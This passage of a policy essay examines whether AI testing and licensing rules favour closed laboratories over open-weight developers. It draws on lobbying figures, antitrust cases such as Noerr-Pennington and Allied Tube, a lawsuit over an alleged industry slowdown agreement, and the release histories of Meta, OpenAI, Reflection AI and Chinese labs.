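Amodei has since asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its principles for legislation include evaluators embedded in each laboratory and limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. These limits would probably hurt Anthropic, since it is one of the leading developers.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has an obvious reason to favor a rule that preserves the current ranking. Whether the proposal would do this depends on whom it covers. If only the leading laboratories had to wait, open-weight developers a few months behind would catch up, and Anthropic would lose much of the advantage its customers pay for. If the developers behind them also had to wait, the gap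 would last longer and Anthropic would benefit.

The June framework's monetary thresholds would exempt many developers behind the frontier. A limit on how fast capabilities can grow, with the same thresholds, would be a sacrifice for Anthropic because it would bind the company but not many of the developers trying to catch up. Supporting such a limit would be better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than anything it has said about open weights. Amodei promises that Anthropic will back state and federal bills according to how well they match his principles. He has an early opportunity to act on that promise with the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit the growth of capabilities.

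### Lobbying and campaign money

Leading the Future, a group of political committees, has opposed strict state regulation in the best-funded campaign in AI politics. It began work in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gives as an individual. One of its first targets was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta has set up its own political committees.

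In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei writes that the money was meant to counter Leading the Future. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals.

Spending on ordinary lobbying was just as lopsided in the early years. In 2024, when the industry was fighting over SB 1047, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so these figures are only a rough guide to its influence on testing rules.

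Political donations do not follow the split between closed and open developers. Brockman helps run one of the largest closed laboratories, yet his donations support a campaign that Nvidia's allies would welcome. If closed laboratories had agreed to use strict rules to remove competitors, his donations would be undermining that plan. At most, the accusation fits Anthropic and perhaps a few others, while much of the industry spent more to prevent such a strategy.

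### Two kinds of capture

Researchers who study influence on AI policy worry more about weak rules than about strict ones. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts were mainly concerned that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers regard as the problem, came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10.

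Seventeen people are too few to measure how common any of this is, and they gave opinions about companies' methods, not direct evidence of motives. But their concern matches what happened afterwards. Legislators removed outside testing from two state laws, and the leaked draft would have made federal enforcement difficult. Agenda-setting also helps explain how a company can gain from talking about catastrophe without any rival paying more, because legislators who spend time on pathogens have less time for copyright or jobs.

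Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that licensing can protect established companies, because newcomers have to meet the cost and wait for permission before they can compete. A government without its own experts may also have to ask those companies what the licence should require. Audits leave more room for newcomers, but they can become a formality if nobody sets standards or checks the auditors.

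Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act does, could create a barrier that only large companies can pass. Sacks's accusation is about this danger. The documents that closed laboratories have written are closer to the opposite danger. Anthropic's draft, for example, lets auditors certify themselves, which could turn the rule into a label that anyone can buy.

### Petitioning the government and agreeing with a rival

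US antitrust law would generally allow a closed laboratory to lobby for testing rules even if its only aim were to destroy its competitors. The Supreme Court set out the principle in Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961), a case that truckers brought against a group of eastern railways. The railways had hired a public relations firm in the 1950s to turn people against long-distance trucking. The firm made its material look like the work of independent citizens' groups, and the campaign helped to persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier lorries. The court ruled for the railways, holding that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, does not forbid people to seek laws that harm their competitors.

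Four years later, in the Pennington case, the court extended this protection to lobbying officials. The large coal companies and the union had urged the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to a federal agency. The protection covered this lobbying even if they hoped to ruin small mines, but it did not cover a private agreement between the union and the large companies to impose wages on those mines. The case also gave economists the idea of raising rivals' costs.

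The Noerr-Pennington doctrine exists because governments need to hear what people want and because the Constitution protects the right to petition. It has an exception for shams, in which a company uses the procedure itself to harm a competitor and does not care about the outcome. For example, if an AI law created a licensing office and a developer of closed models filed baseless objections to all open models just to delay them, the developer could lose its protection. Sincerely asking Congress for a strict licensing law would still be legal.

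Subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. The alleged agreement concerns what the companies would do themselves, regardless of government action, not what they asked governments for.

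Antitrust law usually treats an agreement between competitors to produce less as a serious offence. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses whether a joint pause could be treated this way, even if the laboratories paused to investigate a danger. Felstead argues for changing the law to protect genuine safety cooperation, because fear of a lawsuit may deter it. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks before the subscribers sued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for a waiver.

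The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed. Since Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), a complaint has had to allege more than similar behavior by several companies, and executives' praise for each other's essays does not necessarily show an agreement. Some of the public statements were plainly petitions to government. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine should protect that request from antitrust liability.

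The alleged victims in the suit also differ from those in Sacks's accusation. If the leading closed laboratories secretly agreed to slow down, their customers would get worse models for their money, but open-weight developers outside the agreement would have time to catch up. The suit could succeed without supporting Sacks's accusation.

Private technical standards are more likely to cause antitrust trouble over open weights. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. They won 394 to 390. Many local governments routinely copied the association's code into law, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as lobbying because the association was a private body whose members had commercial interests.

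Lehane says OpenAI wants frontier laboratories to write common standards now, "with or without government support", beginning with how to monitor models. Publishers of open weights cannot monitor their users, so the laboratories could write a standard that no open-weight model would meet. If cloud companies then refused to host models that failed it, an excluded publisher would have a much better case than one that had failed to persuade Congress.

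## What has happened to open-weight developers so far

There seems to be no documented case of a testing law stopping the release of an open-weight model. Developers have delayed or withheld several models since early 2025, but they gave other reasons. Some of the largest Western open releases came after the EU could start imposing fines. This is only weak evidence that the laws are harmless, because most of them require disclosure more than testing, and a developer that drops a model because of a law has little reason to announce it.

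### Releases and legal dates

| Date | Open-weight models | Laws and government action |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI announces an open-weight model | |
| July 2025 | OpenAI delays it; Meta hints that it may close its strongest models | |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | EU duties begin |
| January 2026 | | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| April 2026 | Meta keeps the weights of Muse Spark private | |
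| June 2026 | | A US order leads Anthropic to disable two closed models |
| July 2026 | Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 before publishing its weights | |
| August 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Glimmer, Alibaba publishes Qwen3.8-27B | EU fines begin |
| October 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open, Reflection AI publishes Beam | |
| January 2027 | | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |

New York's law could have influenced these decisions only if developers anticipated it. California's may not cover some of the new open models, because they probably used too little computing power. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion of them at a time. By the usual estimate, the model would cross the EU threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens and California's after almost 400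 trillion.

Reflection AI, a US start-up, trained Beam for two months on several thousand high-end graphics cards, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). If it used 5,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training took about 10²⁵ operations, which is roughly the EU threshold and a tenth of California's. Even with chips three times as fast, Beam would have been well below California's threshold.

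### Why Meta closed one model and opened the next

Meta had the strongest record of publishing weights of any large US company, so its retreat is the most important case. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). By August, the company had also delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model.

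Meta's stated reason was safety. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, especially in biology, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* supports this account. The company rated the model's chemical and biological abilities as likely "high risk" before safeguards were added. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect and deter persistent misuse. The detection systems work only while Meta runs the model, so they would not cover copies that other people ran from published weights.

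However, the same document compares Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the hardest steps in making a weapon. On biological threats, Muse Spark scored 50 and the best open model scored 56. They tied at 92 on carrying out the practical work, and Muse Spark led 67 to 53 on chemical threats. People could therefore already download a model that was about as capable in biology, which makes the marginal risk of publishing Muse Spark look smaller than its rating suggests.

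The Next Web (2026) suggests that Meta closed its model for commercial reasons, because publishing weights gives away technical advances while competitors are trying to catch up. Meta's shares rose 9% on the day of the launch, according to crypto.news, but investors may have liked the model itself more than the decision to close it.

Meta's own safety test apparently stopped this open release, and SB 53 probably played a small part at most. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so Meta may have had a legal reason to take its own rating seriously. But Meta had a framework before SB 53 took effect, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) applies the same standards to open and closed releases.

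Meta changed course within months. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. It released that model's weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta says it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds for release.

The extra training does not fully explain the change, because users can train a model to stop refusing. If biological ability was the obstacle in April, Meta must have reduced that ability, decided that newer open models had lowered the marginal risk, or accepted more risk for other reasons. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because Meta published the weights before its full evaluation report. Zuckerberg has promised that an independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

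Meta also had commercial reasons to return to open weights. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) points to pressure from Chinese models, which were improving. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. An open release also gave Meta an argument to use when seeking political support.

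Meta still keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Wang cites security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Publishing the second-best model makes sense commercially because it attracts developers while Meta keeps its best product closed.

The EU's exemptions for open-source models probably had little to do with the release, though Kitson links the two. Muse Spark Open's licence limits commercial use, which would normally disqualify it, and the exemptions don't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Glimmer, which has a standard open-source licence, is a better candidate for them.

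### What other developers did

OpenAI announced its open-weight model on 31 March 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). Digitimes reported that OpenAI later delayed the model for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released it as gpt-oss on 5 August, three days after the EU duties began. The testing delayed the release by only weeks. The delay also suited OpenAI commercially, because it launched the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss.

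Competition seems to have had more influence than regulation on OpenAI's decision to publish. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted after DeepSeek's success that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

A closed laboratory can also use an open release to hurt its competitors. Willison (2026) reproduces an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, proposing a language model that people could run on their own computers. Altman wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make it harder for start-ups to find investors. OpenAI could have done this without a regulator's help. The email does not show why OpenAI released gpt-oss almost three years later, but it is more direct evidence of a wish to hold back open competitors than anything in the company's testing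 proposals.

Fear of distillation is another reason to withhold weights. The Manhattan Institute thinks it partly explains why the leading laboratories do not open even their older models. That fear would remain if a testing law were repealed, and passing a test would not make a model harder to distill. Meta, by contrast, used distillation to train Glimmer from Muse Spark, and Zuckerberg defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

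Nvidia is expanding its support for open weights. It has its own models, plans to spend $26 billion, and backs Reflection AI. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) presents Beam as a competitor to the Chinese open models. Reflection entered the market when the EU and Californian laws were already in force, which suggests that these laws do not keep out a well-funded newcomer. The company also published tools for checking how customers' changes affect the model's safeguards.

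Non-profit developers provide little evidence either way. A group of Swiss public universities published Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies 6.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, below the threshold for the EU's testing duties. Most non-profit models are smaller, so the testing rules have not yet applied to the developers least able to afford the testing.

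Chinese laboratories have continued to release model weights. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* reports that Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026 and that Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3 under its own licence. In Europe, Mistral has released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, despite being directly subject to EU law.

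The clearest cases of government intervention involve closed models. After the US export order of 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everybody because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request (*OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release*, 2026). In September, it held back another closed model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own researchers' concerns (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

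### Downloads, business use and prices

Llama had 1.2 billion downloads by early 2026, according to crypto.news. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company may download the same model many times, or download it once and serve thousands of customers.

The number of derivative models is a little more informative, since someone had to modify each one. In August 2025, AI Frontiers counted more than 160,000 derivatives of Qwen, 140,000 of Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models. Qwen had about 47% of the three families' total and Mistral had 11%. Developers must have made most of these before the EU AI Act's duties began that month, so the Act cannot explain why Mistral was so far behind.

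Recent figures for business use are hard to find. In mid-2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, estimated that open models handled 13% of businesses' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. If the estimate was right, open models were losing business customers before any of these laws took effect.

Hosted open models can be very cheap. In AISI's cyber tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much to run as Anthropic's Opus. Seven companies offered access to Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, so none of them can easily charge much more than the others. But these figures come from single dates, so they can't show whether a testing rule has helped closed laboratories. That would require tracking the prices of comparable open and closed models before and after the rule took effect.

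### Losing customers to foreign models

A testing rule could hurt domestic open-weight developers without helping closed laboratories much. Suppose a US law delays an American open model that 100 businesses wanted to use. If 70 choose a Chinese open model instead and 30 choose a closed one, Chinese developers gain the most. The rule has raised American open-weight developers' costs, but competition from Chinese models still holds down the closed laboratories' prices.

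If the government also stopped US companies from using the Chinese model, nearly all 100 businesses would have to buy from a closed laboratory, because no other good open model would be available. The two measures together would bring closed laboratories more than three times as many new customers as the testing rule alone. An inquiry into anticompetitive strategy should therefore examine testing rules together with restrictions on foreign models.

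European developers face a similar problem. EU rules formally apply to foreign companies that put models on the European market, but regulators can enforce them much more easily against Mistral in Paris than against a lab with no European office.

Chinese authorities have met leading technology companies to discuss restricting overseas access to the companies' most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If China restricted access, US businesses would lose their main alternative to domestic models, and a testing rule that delayed American open-weight models would help closed laboratories more than it would now.

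### Limits on hosting and business use

If the US government made testing a condition of selling access to any model, as MacCarthy suggests, foreign developers could not avoid a test that domestic developers must take. The rule would reach most users of models as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are an obvious candidate for such a chokepoint.

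Hosting is becoming a weaker chokepoint as hardware improves. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers, and Glimmer needs only one graphics card. Businesses and criminals could therefore keep using many open models without a host. Hosting rules would still affect the closed laboratories' most valuable customers, large companies that need to serve many people at once.

Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models and wants the government to remove "hurdles" for American ones, including limits on training data. His opposition deserves some weight because Meta would benefit if its Chinese competitors disappeared from the US market. Removing the hurdles for American models would serve Meta's interests more directly.

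A narrower option is to limit which models the government itself uses. TechCentral.ie reported in October 2026 that US federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek. A government has good reason to be careful about software that handles its secrets, and a purchasing rule leaves private businesses free to choose. But government suppliers may prefer to use one model for all their customers, so the rule can affect the private market too.

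The Manhattan Institute proposes increasing the supply of American open-weight models instead. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. Under the proposal, any laboratory that accepted this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models passed independent risk evaluations. Businesses could then plan around American open models, which now appear irregularly. Testing would become a step toward open release, and closed laboratories that accepted would have to publish models that compete with their own products. They might refuse if they valued the protection less than the revenue they would lose.

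### Why the dates cannot settle the question

Simply comparing releases before and after a law can be misleading. Meta, Reflection and Mistral all released large open models within three months of the EU gaining the power to impose fines. Chinese competition, new investment and Meta's change of strategy are more plausible causes of these releases than the threat of fines, and they could also hide a real deterrent effect.

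There are also too few developers for the number of open releases to be a reliable measure of the law's effect, since a year with few releases could easily be due to chance. If five Western companies each had an independent 50% chance of publishing a major open model in any given year, whatever the law required, there would be a 19% chance that no more than one of them did so.

Researchers have no good comparison group either. Economists could compare US drug companies with British ones because Britain introduced similar rules later. Chinese AI laboratories are a poor comparison because they face US chip controls and their own government's rules. Developers below the legal thresholds also differ, since most could not afford to train a frontier model. And companies may change their plans while legislators are still debating a bill, so the date it takes effect may be the wrong one to study.

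An AI regulator could record when each developer submitted a model, how long testing took, and whether the developer then released, changed or withdrew it. Economists have used the FDA's application and approval dates in this way to measure how long medicines and devices waited. If the AI regulator kept separate records for open and closed models, researchers could at least see whether open ones waited longer. They would still miss the models that developers never submitted.
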